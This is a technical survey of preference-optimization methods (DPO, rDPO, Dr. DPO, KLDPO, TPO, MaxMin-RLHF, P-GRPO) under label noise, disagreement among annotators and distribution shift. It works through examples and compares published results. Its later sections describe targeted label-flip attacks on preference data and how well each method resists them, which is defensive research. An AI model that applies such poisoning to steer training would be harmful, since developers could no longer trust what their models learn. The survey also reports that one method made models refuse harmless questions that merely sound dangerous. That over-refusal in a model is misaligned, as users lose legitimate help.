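Training for the worst case pulls a model's predictions towards 50%. If the true share could be anything from 60% to 80%, the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss is 60%, the value in the range closest to 50%. If the range includes 50%, that prediction is 50%. For any such range around a recorded 70%, the prediction is between 50% and 70%, so this kind of robust training never makes long answers the default, even when the set includes world C.

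KLDPO divides the log-odds of the recorded share by $1 + 1/\tau$, which makes the split less extreme. Dr. DPO makes it more extreme at temperatures above 1, because it divides the log-odds by $1 - 1/\beta'$.

The next table shows how this affects users. It assumes unlimited labels, a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a reference model that gives short and long answers equally often. For DPO-PRO, the developer records the 70% as a single probability.

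| Method | Fitted share preferring the short answer | How often the model answers briefly | Users who get what they prefer in world A | In world B | In world C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70% | Nearly 100% | 100% | 70% | 30% |
| TPO, label radius 0.1 only | 63% | Nearly 100% | 100% | 70% | 30% |
| KLDPO, temperature 1 | 60% | 99% | 99% | 69% | 31% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho$ of 0.1 | 56% | 90% | 90% | 66% | 34% |
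| KLDPO, temperature 0.1 | 52% | 68% | 68% | 57% | 43% |
| Any set that forces an even split | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Each percentage point gained in world C comes with a loss of one point in world B and 2.5 points in world A. A developer who can learn nothing about future users may still accept this trade, since in the last row half of those users are guaranteed to get what they want, but it is a poor choice for a developer who could ask 25 of them.

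World B is the clearest case in which protecting against shift doesn't address differences between people. Its users are the same mix of people as its annotators, so there is no shift to protect against. Hedging makes the model give the long answer more often, but at random, so people who dislike long answers are as likely to get one as people who want them. Changing the radius changes only how likely the long answer is. To give each person the answer they prefer, the model needs some information about who is asking.

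## Methods built for people who differ

When users disagree, a developer can look for one answer that suits everyone tolerably well, or find out who wants what and answer accordingly. Most methods for either approach need annotator identifiers, because with anonymous labels a developer can't tell a minority with firm preferences from many annotators who waver.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of reader. The numbers are rewards.

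| Type of reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mildly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

DPO favours medium summaries even though they have the lowest average reward. Against a short summary, the medium one wins 5% of the time with readers who want brevity and 73% of the time with everyone else, or 50.3% overall. It does equally well against the long summary, and short and long tie, so the medium summary has the highest Borda count. Readers who want brevity lose far more from a medium summary than the others gain, but the comparisons don't record that.

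If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model produces the three lengths equally often, DPO would produce a medium summary 36% of the time. The best policy for the average reward would produce one 2% of the time and split the rest between short and long summaries.

Real opinions can produce the same result. In one Pew question that Shirali and colleagues analysed, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count ranked the third of the four answer options first, although it was not the favourite of any political group.

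No single policy can earn more than 1.33 on average from these readers. Giving each of them their favourite length would earn 3.

### Correcting DPO with linked labels

DPO goes wrong here because it treats the population as one person with the average reward. The average gap between the medium and short summaries is −1/3, and a single person with that gap would pick the medium one 41.7% of the time, not 50.3%. Shirali and colleagues add a term for the variation between people. Their corrected DPO predicts each choice with

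$$\sigma(h) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V$$

where $h$ is the reward gap implied by the language model, $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function and $V$ is the variance of the gap between people. A developer can estimate $V$ from pairs of labels by the same person, as described earlier. The strength $\lambda$ is 0 in ordinary DPO and 1 in theory. With the true variance of 3.56, the formula predicts 48.9% for the medium summary, which is much closer to the real figure.

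That still doesn't reverse the ranking in this example. The recorded share is just above 50%, and with the paper's estimate of $V$ the model would rank the short summary first only if $\lambda$ exceeded about 2.4. Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation with 40 possible answers and three types of user. A strength of 1 was enough to make the model favour the answers with the highest average reward, and the model favoured them more at larger values.

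An exact solution exists if every type labels every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that everyone picks the first answer rather than everyone picking the second are $e$ to the power of the summed reward gaps. The developer can therefore keep only the unanimous pairs and train on

$$-\log\sigma(K h)$$

where $K$ is the number of types and $h$ is the implied gap in favour of the unanimous choice. All three types of reader pick the medium summary over the short one 2.5% of the time and the short one 6.9% of the time, so the unanimous labels point the right way. The other 91% of the label sets go to waste. Shirali and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable with more than three types, because any loss of this direct kind that reaches the right policy must ignore pairs with disagreement.

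They tried the unanimous loss on Llama 3 8B with three simulated types who differed over length. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for a model trained directly. To get the data, they repeatedly drew each type's choice until all three matched, so the comparison leaves out the method's main drawback, the extra choices needed to reach agreement. Their more practical suggestion is to train a reward model for each type, average the predictions, relabel the dataset with the result and run ordinary DPO.

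### Predicting a spread of rewards

If nobody knows the types, a reward model can still predict how much people's rewards for an answer vary. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity. Their reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide distribution is a sign of hidden context, and a developer can use it to avoid answers that some people might hate.

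One common version gives each answer a bell curve with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. The chance that people prefer the first answer is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A 70/30 split can come from a small gap between the means or from a large gap with wide curves. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can't fix the scale of either.

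They solve this with two extra labels per answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the bell-curve values that match the shares of people who place the answer above each threshold, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people put an answer above the lower threshold and 16% put it above the higher one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. People comparing these two answers directly would split 50/50, so the comparison wouldn't show which answer is more divisive.

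Fang and colleagues train on the comparisons and the threshold labels together, and report that this improves both the reward models and the trained language models on four datasets where opinions are divided, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. However, they made the threshold labels from the scores of another reward model or an AI judge. Each answer gets one verdict per threshold rather than verdicts from different people, so the estimated spread may partly reflect how hard the scores are to predict from the text.

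A developer can also use the spread when choosing among finished answers. In *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the system generates several candidates and picks the one with the highest

$$-\frac{1}{\kappa}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\kappa R}\big]$$

where $R$ is satisfaction, which varies from person to person, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly to avoid low values. When $\kappa$ is close to zero, this is the average. With the three types of reader, it prefers a short or long summary if $\kappa$ is below about 0.21 and the medium one above that. The method needs no retraining, but it does need several people's ratings for each candidate or a substitute for them. Zou and colleagues use variation in a reward model's scores when they slightly alter the input.

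### Finding the groups

A spread shows that people disagree, not who is on which side. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, sort annotators into groups by alternating between two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that annotator's choices taken together.
2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it.

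The developer has to supply annotator identifiers and the number of groups. In the paper's test, GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators, each following one of two sets of instructions. After four rounds, the algorithm had assigned all of them to the correct group.

Real annotators are harder to sort into groups. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, took 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts and divided them into two groups. A single reward model for all 21 people predicted 52.1% of held-out choices, and the two group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three figures are so close to guessing that the gain is little evidence that the groups are real.

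*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) measures the difference between what a group's members would get if each received their own favourite answer and what they get from the best single policy for the group. This difference is a useful way to judge a grouping once rewards are known. It is $3 - 1.33 = 1.67$ for the three types of reader taken together, and 0 when readers are grouped by type. The paper's guarantee on how well a policy serves a group becomes tighter as the difference shrinks. The guarantee holds for every group at once, even if groups overlap.

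### Answering each group differently

With groups in hand, the developer can train a model that takes the user's group into account. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, adapt a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm called group relative policy optimization. (This is the other GRPO, in which a "group" is a batch of answers to one prompt.) The standard algorithm reinforces answers that score above the average of their batch. The adapted version, P-GRPO, compares each reward $R$ with the past rewards for users of the same kind:

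$$A = \frac{R-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

where $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the running mean and standard deviation for preference group $p$. If a group is hard to please and its rewards average 0.3, an answer that earns 0.5 gets reinforced, whereas the same 0.5 counts against an answer for a group that averages 0.8.

The main test used film-viewing records. A model read a user's age, gender, occupation and recent films, then picked which of four films the user watched next. With users divided into ten groups by demographics, P-GRPO was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the standard algorithm. The paper also gives figures of 65.8% and 63.8% for what seems to be the same comparison, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Variational Preference Learning, which infers each user's tastes as a hidden variable, reached 75.3%. But its accuracy differed by 23 percentage points between the best-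 and worst-served groups, compared with 11 for P-GRPO.

Users can also state what they want. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026), the prompt opens with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and one model learns to follow any such weights. When asked about animals to hunt for fun, the model lists some at full helpfulness, adds a reminder about local laws at equal weights, and refuses at full harmlessness. The method requires a reward model for each objective but no information about annotators. It works only for differences that the developer has named and that users can express as numbers.

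### Training for the worst-served group

Sometimes the model has to treat everyone alike, because it can't tell users apart or because the developer wants one standard for, say, safety. Chakraborty and colleagues then train for whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]$$

with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. At each step, the algorithm works out the average reward of every group under the current model, picks the lowest, and takes a reinforcement-learning step to raise it.

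The first experiment showed how poorly a single reward model can predict a minority's choices. When the two groups were the same size, the model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group had ten times as many users, it predicted 71.6% and 42.0%. GPT-4 then compared the trained language models' answers with the starting model's from each group's point of view.

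| Dataset | Smaller group: single reward, 10:1 | Smaller group: single reward, 1:1 | Smaller group: MaxMin-RLHF | Larger group: single reward, 10:1 | Larger group: MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% | 55.1% | 57.5% |
| P2 | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| P3 | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 57.8% |

MaxMin-RLHF helped the smaller group without hurting the larger one. But its reward models came from an even mix of users, so the fairer comparison is the 1:1 column, where the gains are 8, 2 and 3 points. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

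Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do something similar without reward models. Their method minimises the DPO loss of the group with the highest loss, $\max_g \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g)$, where $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the data from group $g$. Each group has a weight $w_g$. After drawing a comparison from group $g$ with loss $\ell$, the algorithm updates

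$$w_g \leftarrow w_g \exp\!\big(\eta\,\ell\,N/N_g\big)$$

and rescales the weights to add up to one. It then takes a gradient step on that comparison, multiplied by $w_g N/N_g$. Here $\eta$ is a step size, $N$ the number of comparisons and $N_g$ the number from group $g$, so the ratio makes up for how rarely the algorithm draws from small groups. Weights grow with accumulated loss, and training shifts towards groups that the model predicts badly.

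The method needs group labels, and the prompt includes the user's group. The model can therefore give different groups different answers, and the worst-case objective mainly keeps a small or difficult group from being neglected during training. Ramesh and colleagues tested a version with a squared loss on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. This version reduced the highest loss among the countries and raised the lowest accuracy. The researchers expect little benefit when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

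### Average or minimum

In the example with three types of reader, the best summary depends on the choice of objective. DPO's supposed mistake of producing the medium summary is the fairest outcome under the max-min rule, because readers of the third type get nothing from any other summary.

Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons can't support a max-min rule. Adding 5 to each of the third type's rewards doesn't change those readers' choices, but it makes them the best-off type. The max-min rule would then ignore them and split its summaries evenly between short and long. The average reward rises by the same amount for all three lengths, so their ranking stays the same. Shirali and colleagues prove that only weighted sums always keep their ranking under such shifts. MaxMin-RLHF is vulnerable to this problem because its reward models are learned from comparisons and have arbitrary zero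 points.

Measuring each type's gain over the reference model cancels any added constant. But if the reference model writes each length a third of the time, the max-min policy for these readers is the reference model itself, because any change makes at least one type worse off. Group Robust Preference Optimization also avoids the constants, because its loss depends only on differences in reward. But that loss measures how well the model predicts a group's choices, not how well off the group is.

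The argument for maximising the minimum is that, in an average, a large group's small gains can outweigh a small group's large losses. If a group makes up 2% of users, a policy that takes 10 points of reward from each of them and gives everyone else 0.21 raises the average. When Lee and colleagues developed their method for stated weights, they similarly proved that maximising an average over possible weights can sacrifice a small region where users are hard to serve. They also could not tell in advance where that region would be. Concentrating training on balanced weights was the best of three fixed schemes for trading harmlessness against helpfulness, but the worst for trading humour against helpfulness.

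Their method keeps shifting training towards the weights on which the current model performs worst. On two pairs of objectives, it produced better results for the worst-performing weights than any competing method did. The algorithm decides where to shift based roughly on each answer's rank within its batch, so adding a constant to an objective's rewards has no effect. The weights are on objectives rather than groups of people, but averaging works the same way mathematically.

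Other methods balance average and worst-group performance. Ramesh and colleagues describe a parameter that trades one for the other, though they leave open how to set it. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), which is about whose feedback to collect, uses a family of objectives that approaches the max-min rule at one extreme. With suitable weights, an objective from this family can guarantee every group a minimum and otherwise keep the average as high as possible.

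The proof covers only what comparisons alone can support, and Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off needs evidence of how well off people are, such as ratings of whether each answer is acceptable. These ratings would set the zero points, provided that "acceptable" means roughly the same to everyone.

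### When a group consists of mistakes

Suppose each annotator in world A judges five pairs that differ in length. With 30% of labels flipped, 16% of annotators will by chance choose the long answer at least three times. An algorithm set to find two groups can put these annotators together. It will then learn a reward model that favours long answers, because 64% of the group's labels do, even though no annotator actually prefers them. The assignments are stable because each annotator's labels fit their own group's model best.

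Training for the worst-served group then makes matters worse. If each group's two rewards average zero, the max-min policy gives the long answer half the time. The table compares this with other approaches, assuming that the developer uses the same five questions to group future users and that the penalty for departing from the reference model is small.

| Method | Users who get what they prefer in world A | In world B | In world C |
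|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 100% | 70% | 30% |
| Max-min, true groups known | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Max-min, two groups found from five labels each | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Personalised, two groups found from five labels each | 84% | 100% | 100% |

More labels per person would help. With 25 each, fewer than 2% of annotators in world A would choose the long answer more than half the time. Another check, which needs no additional labels, is to hold out some of each person's labels and see whether the groups predict them. In world A, the annotators grouped as preferring long answers would choose the short one on 70% of the held-out pairs, like everyone else. This check can't identify people who repeat the same mistake.

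Models that predict a spread have no such check if labels are anonymous. Given a 70/30 split, they infer the same ratio of mean gap to spread whether the 30% are labeling errors or real differences in preference. Zou and colleagues include both differing preferences and evaluation noise in their definition of satisfaction, so their rule can reject a good answer because it is hard to judge. Suppose a technical answer has an average rating of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 1, and a simpler one has an average of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If ratings are normally distributed, the simpler answer scores 0.96 at $\kappa = 1$ and the technical one 0.70, so the rule picks the simpler answer even if all the scatter comes from careless raters.

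Corrected DPO is safer because in world A the estimated variance is zero and the method reduces to DPO. It can still go wrong if some annotators are more careless than others. If half never err and the other half flip 40% of their labels, the two groups' choice probabilities differ just as they would if the second group had weaker preferences.

Label noise can also dominate a worst-group objective. Suppose one group never mislabels and another flips 30% of its labels. No model can get the second group's average loss below 0.61, so the worst-group loss stays the same whether the model predicts the first group's choices perfectly or with only 54% confidence. Meanwhile the noisy group keeps gaining weight. With a step size of 0.01 and a loss difference of 0.5, its weight relative to the other group grows about 150-fold in 1,000 steps. This is inferred from the update rule, not shown by experiment.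 Ramesh and colleagues varied the size and difficulty of their groups, and in the survey test they used each country's most popular answer as the winner, which removed both errors and minority answers within countries. A sensible precaution would be to subtract from each group's loss the loss that a model trained on that group alone can reach.

Wang and colleagues tested what happens when group labels are wrong by replacing a growing share of them with random ones and retraining P-GRPO on the film task.

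| Group labels replaced at random | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| 25% | 75.2% | 11.7 |
| 50% | 74.3% | 12.0 |
| 75% | 73.9% | 18.7 |
| 100% | 72.0% | 18.4 |
| Standard algorithm, no groups | 71.9% | 12.5 |

About half of the gain remained when three quarters of the group labels were random, and almost none remained when all of them were. Wang and colleagues describe the gap between groups as returning to the baseline level, but when 75% or more of the labels were random, it was about 6 points wider than with no groups. Putting everyone in one group gave 73.0%, a point more than random groups, so a developer who distrusts the groups may do better without them. The test covers people placed in the wrong group, not wrong choices. Its correct answers were films that users had actually watched, rather than comparisons they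 had made.

### When future users are different

A change in the mix of users does little harm to a personalised model. In world C, such a model gives long answers to the users who want them, whether those users are 30% of the total or 70%. The max-min policy doesn't depend on the mix either. If the policy maximises average reward, however, the developer has to reweight the types of user to match future users.

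New kinds of people are a bigger problem. Chakraborty and colleagues' reward models could place users absent from training into groups, but those users came from the same two simulated types as the training users. Someone with a third set of preferences would be placed in the closer group, even if neither fit well. The preferences of people in an age or occupation group can also change while the group labels stay the same, and Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that preferences are stable.

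Dividing the data also leaves each group with fewer examples, which should make unfamiliar prompts and answers harder to handle. On the film task, increasing the number of groups from 20 to 50 lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 74.1% and widened the gap between groups from 7 points to 27.

Some direct evidence suggests that a model trained to follow stated preferences can also follow new ones. Lee and colleagues trained a model on one pair of objectives and tested it on another, changing only the instruction in the prompt. Its answers covered four to five times the range of the untrained base model's answers under the same instructions.

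A model that infers preferences from choices must start with an assumption about each new user, usually that they come from the same mix of preferences as the training data. In world E, 25% of annotators prefer long answers and 10% of labels are flipped. If a new user picks a short answer, the model would estimate a 3.6% chance that they actually prefer long ones. If 70% of new users prefer long answers, the true chance is 21%. A second short choice lowers that true chance to 3%, so asking twice largely corrects the error from assuming the wrong mix.

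## Head-to-head tests across the three problems

Four studies from 2026 compared several methods, often on problems the methods were not designed for. Their results conflict, most sharply over Dr. DPO. When 30% of labels were flipped at random, Dr. DPO ended up twice as far from the right policy as plain DPO in one study, but was the strongest established method in another.

### Random flips and targeted flips

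In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai ran the Reddit test on a log-linear policy instead of a full language model. A small frozen network turns each prompt and answer into 384 numbers, and training adjusts only the weight on each number. The score is the KL divergence from the policy that DPO learns from the unaltered labels, averaged over 5,000 held-out prompts with 100 candidate answers each, so lower is better.

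The researchers flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the pairs whose answers differ most in the 384 numbers, and on pairs chosen to steer training towards a particular policy. They gave rDPO the true flip rate and ran Dr. DPO at its default temperature.

| Method | No flips | Random flips | Flips on the most different pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
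| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | About 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| DPO with an extra penalty for leaving the reference | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |

A small example explains most of this pattern. Suppose 80% of people prefer the short answer on every pair. If 30% of labels flip at random, 62% of the recorded labels favor the short answer. DPO fits that 62%, while rDPO recovers the true 80%. Dr. DPO overshoots 80%, moving towards 100%, and KLDPO, at the temperature of 0.05 used here, stays at about 51%.

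If the same number of flips all fall on half of the pairs, 60% of the labels there are wrong. The recorded share on those pairs is 44%, which puts the long answer ahead. rDPO, correcting for a flip rate of 0.3, lowers the share to 35%, and Dr. DPO drives it towards zero. On the other half, where no label is wrong, rDPO raises the share from 80% to an impossible 125%, so training widens the margin without limit. KLDPO stays near 50% on both halves.

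The gradient of the log-linear policy shows why rDPO works so well on random flips. Let $v$ be the direction in which training must move to favour a pair's true winner, and $V$ the sum of these directions over all pairs. Flipping a label changes that pair's pull on the model by $-v$, whatever the current margin. Randomly flipping 30% of labels therefore subtracts about $0.3V$ from the total pull. It also shrinks the recorded sum, which adds up the directions favouring the labelled winners, from $V$ to about $0.4V$. At this flip rate rDPO adds 0.75 times the recorded sum, or $0.3V$, which replaces what the flips removed. Targeted flips change the direction of the recorded sum as well as its size, so rDPO's correction points the wrong way.

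Dr. DPO fails on targeted flips for a different reason. Once the model starts to fit the wrong labels, the correct labels that contradict them have a high loss, so Dr. DPO gives them less weight.

Under this account, Dr. DPO should also have gone beyond DPO on the unaltered data, because Reddit users disagree even without added flips. But the measured distance was almost zero, and Yang, Xu and Lai don't explain why.

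Much of KLDPO's and WDPO's protection against targeted flips seems to come from staying near the reference model, since adding a simple penalty for leaving it cut DPO's score on those flips from 0.289 to 0.130.

Such a penalty helps only when a large share of the labels is corrupted. Yang, Xu and Lai repeated the targeted test with 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. With 5% of labels flipped, the penalty roughly doubled the learned policy's distance from the clean policy, or increased it even more. With 20% flipped, the penalty reduced the distance on all three datasets, for example from 0.076 to 0.040 on the Reddit data.

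Even a method designed for deliberately flipped labels depends on which pairs are flipped. Yang, Xu and Lai propose removing the 30% of pairs that could change the model most if flipped. When exactly those pairs had wrong labels, removing them lowered the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. With targeted flips, the removed pairs included only 42% of the wrong labels, and the distance rose from 0.289 to 0.335.

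### Four kinds of simulated shift

Jian and Yang ran the broadest test of distribution shift, using short social-media texts. A language model wrote eight continuations of the first four tokens of each text. A reward model scored each continuation for fear and anger, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones were paired for comparison. During training, fear made up 80% of the score and anger 20%.

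The test sets introduced each shift separately, then all three together. For group shift, Jian and Yang sorted the texts into six clusters, which each made up between 3% and 40% of the training data, and gave each cluster an equal share of the test set. For prompt shift, they replaced at most one word per prompt with a synonym. For preference shift, they swapped the weights on fear and anger. The table gives the average percentage of test comparisons that each model ranked correctly.

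| Base model | Method | No shift | Group | Prompt | Preference | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DPO | 86.9 | 81.8 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| | Dr. DPO | 84.8 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 82.2 | 81.3 |
| | WDPO | 84.9 | 82.7 | 85.1 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| | TPO | 87.0 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | DPO | 88.8 | 88.2 | 87.8 | 86.9 | 87.4 |
| | Dr. DPO | 84.2 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 82.9 | 85.5 |
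| | WDPO | 87.5 | 87.2 | 87.8 | 85.3 | 86.7 |
| | TPO | 90.6 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 88.3 | 88.3 |

WDPO beat DPO under every shift on Qwen but under none on Llama, possibly because shift hurt DPO less on Llama. DPO lost about 4 to 5 points under shift on Qwen and less than 2 on Llama. That left little damage for WDPO to prevent on Llama, so its conservatism may have lowered performance there more than it helped.

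TPO led throughout, but protection against shift explains only part of its lead. On Llama, it beat DPO by 1.8 points without shift and by about 1 point under each shift. On Qwen, its advantage over DPO was almost zero without shift and more than 2 points with it. Tuning may also have helped, because the search for TPO's settings covered 640 combinations, while the competing methods have fewer settings and sometimes ran at their published defaults.

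Jian and Yang also tested each of TPO's three components alone. Under preference shift on Qwen, the component designed for prompts reached 85.0%, while the one designed for preferences reached 83.3%. Over three runs, that gap is larger than the usual variation between runs. This is probably because the preference component treats fearful and angry texts alike, so it cannot account in advance for anger mattering more. It mainly reduces the margins, but accuracy depends only on which answer ranks higher. Training on altered prompts can affect which features the model learns to rely on.

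The preference shift was also much milder than one would expect from the swapped weights. DPO still ranked 83% of pairs correctly on Qwen and 87% on Llama, so fear and anger must favour the same answer on most pairs. World C is a much larger shift, because most users there want the opposite of what most annotators wanted.

The component that reweights groups does the same job as Group Robust Preference Optimization. Under group shift, it barely improved on DPO's accuracy for the worst-served cluster, with 76.8% against 76.2% on Qwen and 83.4% for both on Llama. But the clusters are kinds of text, and the same scoring rule labeled all of them, so the mix of groups changes in this test but all the groups have the same preferences.

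In a separate test on Llama, Jian and Yang flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels. When the flips were random, rDPO did best, and TPO usually beat DPO. When the flips were on the easy pairs, those with the largest reward gaps, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates and TPO did best at high ones. A few wrong labels on easy pairs stand out, so Dr. DPO can discount them, but if most easy pairs are mislabeled, the model learns the errors instead. Jian and Yang tuned every method on correct labels, which developers rarely have.

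### Safety training with random flips

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, trained models on about 27,000 comparisons in which annotators had chosen the safer answer. Their method, CompassDPO, starts with ordinary DPO for the first 30% of training, then partly reverses the labels that the model contradicts most strongly, within a fixed budget. It also softly caps the largest losses throughout training. The main measure is how often GPT-4.1 mini judged a model's answer safer than the dataset's chosen answer. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 40.2% before training.

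| Method | No flips | 30% random flips | Share of the gain over the untrained model that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 41.8% | 40% |
| cDPO | 45.3% | 42.7% | 50% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 43.0% | 44% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 52.9% | 74% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 55.1% | 76% |

Dr. DPO led DPO by 13 points with no labels flipped and by 11 points with 30% flipped, so most of its lead comes from something other than resistance to the added errors. Dr. DPO kept a larger share of its gain after the flips, but DPO had gained so little that its share is hard to measure reliably.

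The results on unflipped labels suggest that the lead comes from exaggerating the recorded majority. On the three larger models (3 to 8 billion parameters), cDPO scored lowest, followed by DPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO. On Llama-3-8B, for example, they scored 59.5%, 69.2%, 82.1% and 82.5%. The methods fall in the same order by how much they exaggerate a recorded majority, from cDPO, which shrinks it, to Dr. DPO, which pushes it to the limit. If the majority label usually marks the safer answer, exaggerating the majority will produce a safer model.

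The same holds for unfamiliar prompts. Liu and colleagues tested the models on four outside collections of harmful requests and averaged the share of unsafe answers over two automated judges. For Llama-3-8B, the share was 30.7% with cDPO, 22.9% with DPO, 4.0% with rDPO, 2.1% with Dr. DPO and 2.0% with CompassDPO. The prompts had shifted, but refusing was still the right response, so methods that amplify the majority preference in the training data did well though they weren't designed for shift. They would do badly if the shift reversed what people want.

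On harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, Dr. DPO refused more often than DPO or CompassDPO. Deleting the pairs with the highest losses, instead of capping their losses, made the model slightly safer. But the model also did worse on tests of knowledge and conversation and refused more harmless questions, so some of the deleted pairs must have been useful.

### Two kinds of noise

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, ask whether a correction should treat a whole answer alike, since a rejected answer can contain sound reasoning and a chosen one can contain mistakes. PORT gives a separate weight to each token, the word or part of a word that a language model processes at one time. It ranks all the tokens in a batch by how probable the model finds them. If $F_w$ and $F_l$ are the ranks, from 0 to 1, of the tokens at the same position in the chosen and rejected answers, the weight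 is

$$w = 1.5\,\exp\big(-0.3\,(F_l-F_w)\big)$$

The weight falls when the rejected answer's token is more probable, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign of a wrong label.

They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on data with 30% of the labels flipped at random, then scored its answers with a separate reward model. DPO scored 2.66, cDPO 3.18, rDPO 3.30, Dr. DPO 3.39 and PORT 3.82. The difference between rDPO and Dr. DPO is smaller than the variation between runs, and rDPO came out slightly ahead when GPT was the judge. cDPO beat DPO in this test, but Devanathan and colleagues found the opposite.

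PORT's lead is hard to attribute to spotting bad tokens. With these settings every weight lies between 1.1 and 2.0, so even the token most strongly suspected of being bad counts for more than it would under DPO. A uniform weight of 1.5 would have the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ in the DPO loss by 1.5. A fair comparison would need a DPO run with $\beta$ increased in this way and no token weights.

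Zhu and colleagues also compared random flips with exaggerated randomness in choices, which puts most of the wrong labels on close pairs. They trained on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data with 40% noise and measured the share of safe answers.

| Method | Random flips | Excess choice randomness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 38% | 38% |
| Dr. DPO | 48% | 44% |
| PORT | 53% | 49% |

Both corrections helped less with choice randomness, and the paper's theory predicts a limit of this kind. When choices are exactly as random as the model assumes, reweighting has no benefit in theory because there is no excess noise to remove. For random flips, the theory predicts that reweighting can hurt early in training, when the model can't yet distinguish good labels from bad, and can help later, when wrong labels dominate the gradient.

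GPT win rates give the same ranking but add little evidence. Across the methods tested with random flips, the win rate rose almost linearly with safety, by about 0.8 points for every point.

### Why Dr. DPO comes first in one test and near last in another

The temperature can't explain the conflict, because Yang, Xu and Lai set it to 1, and so did Liu and colleagues. The two studies score results differently. Yang, Xu and Lai count any departure from clean DPO as an error, even if it makes the answers better. If Dr. DPO takes a 62% majority to 100% where clean DPO would stop at 80%, it scores badly on their measure, but a safety judge counts the same change as an improvement.

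The choice of measure can reverse a ranking even within one study. Dr. DPO came last on Llama under every shift that Jian and Yang simulated. When they trained the same base model on other data and tested it on six general benchmarks, Dr. DPO averaged 29.0%, ahead of TPO (28.8%), DPO (28.3%) and WDPO (28.0%). These differences are small, but in the shift tests Dr. DPO trailed by 2 to 5 points.

Model size and training length also matter. The log-linear policy has 384 adjustable weights for 160,000 comparisons, so it can't memorise individual labels. Wrong labels have to cancel out across many pairs, as rDPO's proof describes. The models in *CompassDPO* have billions of parameters and only 27,000 comparisons. Training length differs even more. The log-linear policy made the equivalent of 16,000 passes over its data, while the language models made one. Plain DPO had barely improved Pythia by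 the end of that pass, so a method that kept moving the model toward the majority's preferences could still do much better.

Tuning affects rDPO most. It used the true flip rate in the log-linear test, a rate tuned on clean labels in Jian and Yang's test, and a published default in *CompassDPO*. Its fall from first place to the middle of the table may partly reflect how much information about the noise the researchers supplied.

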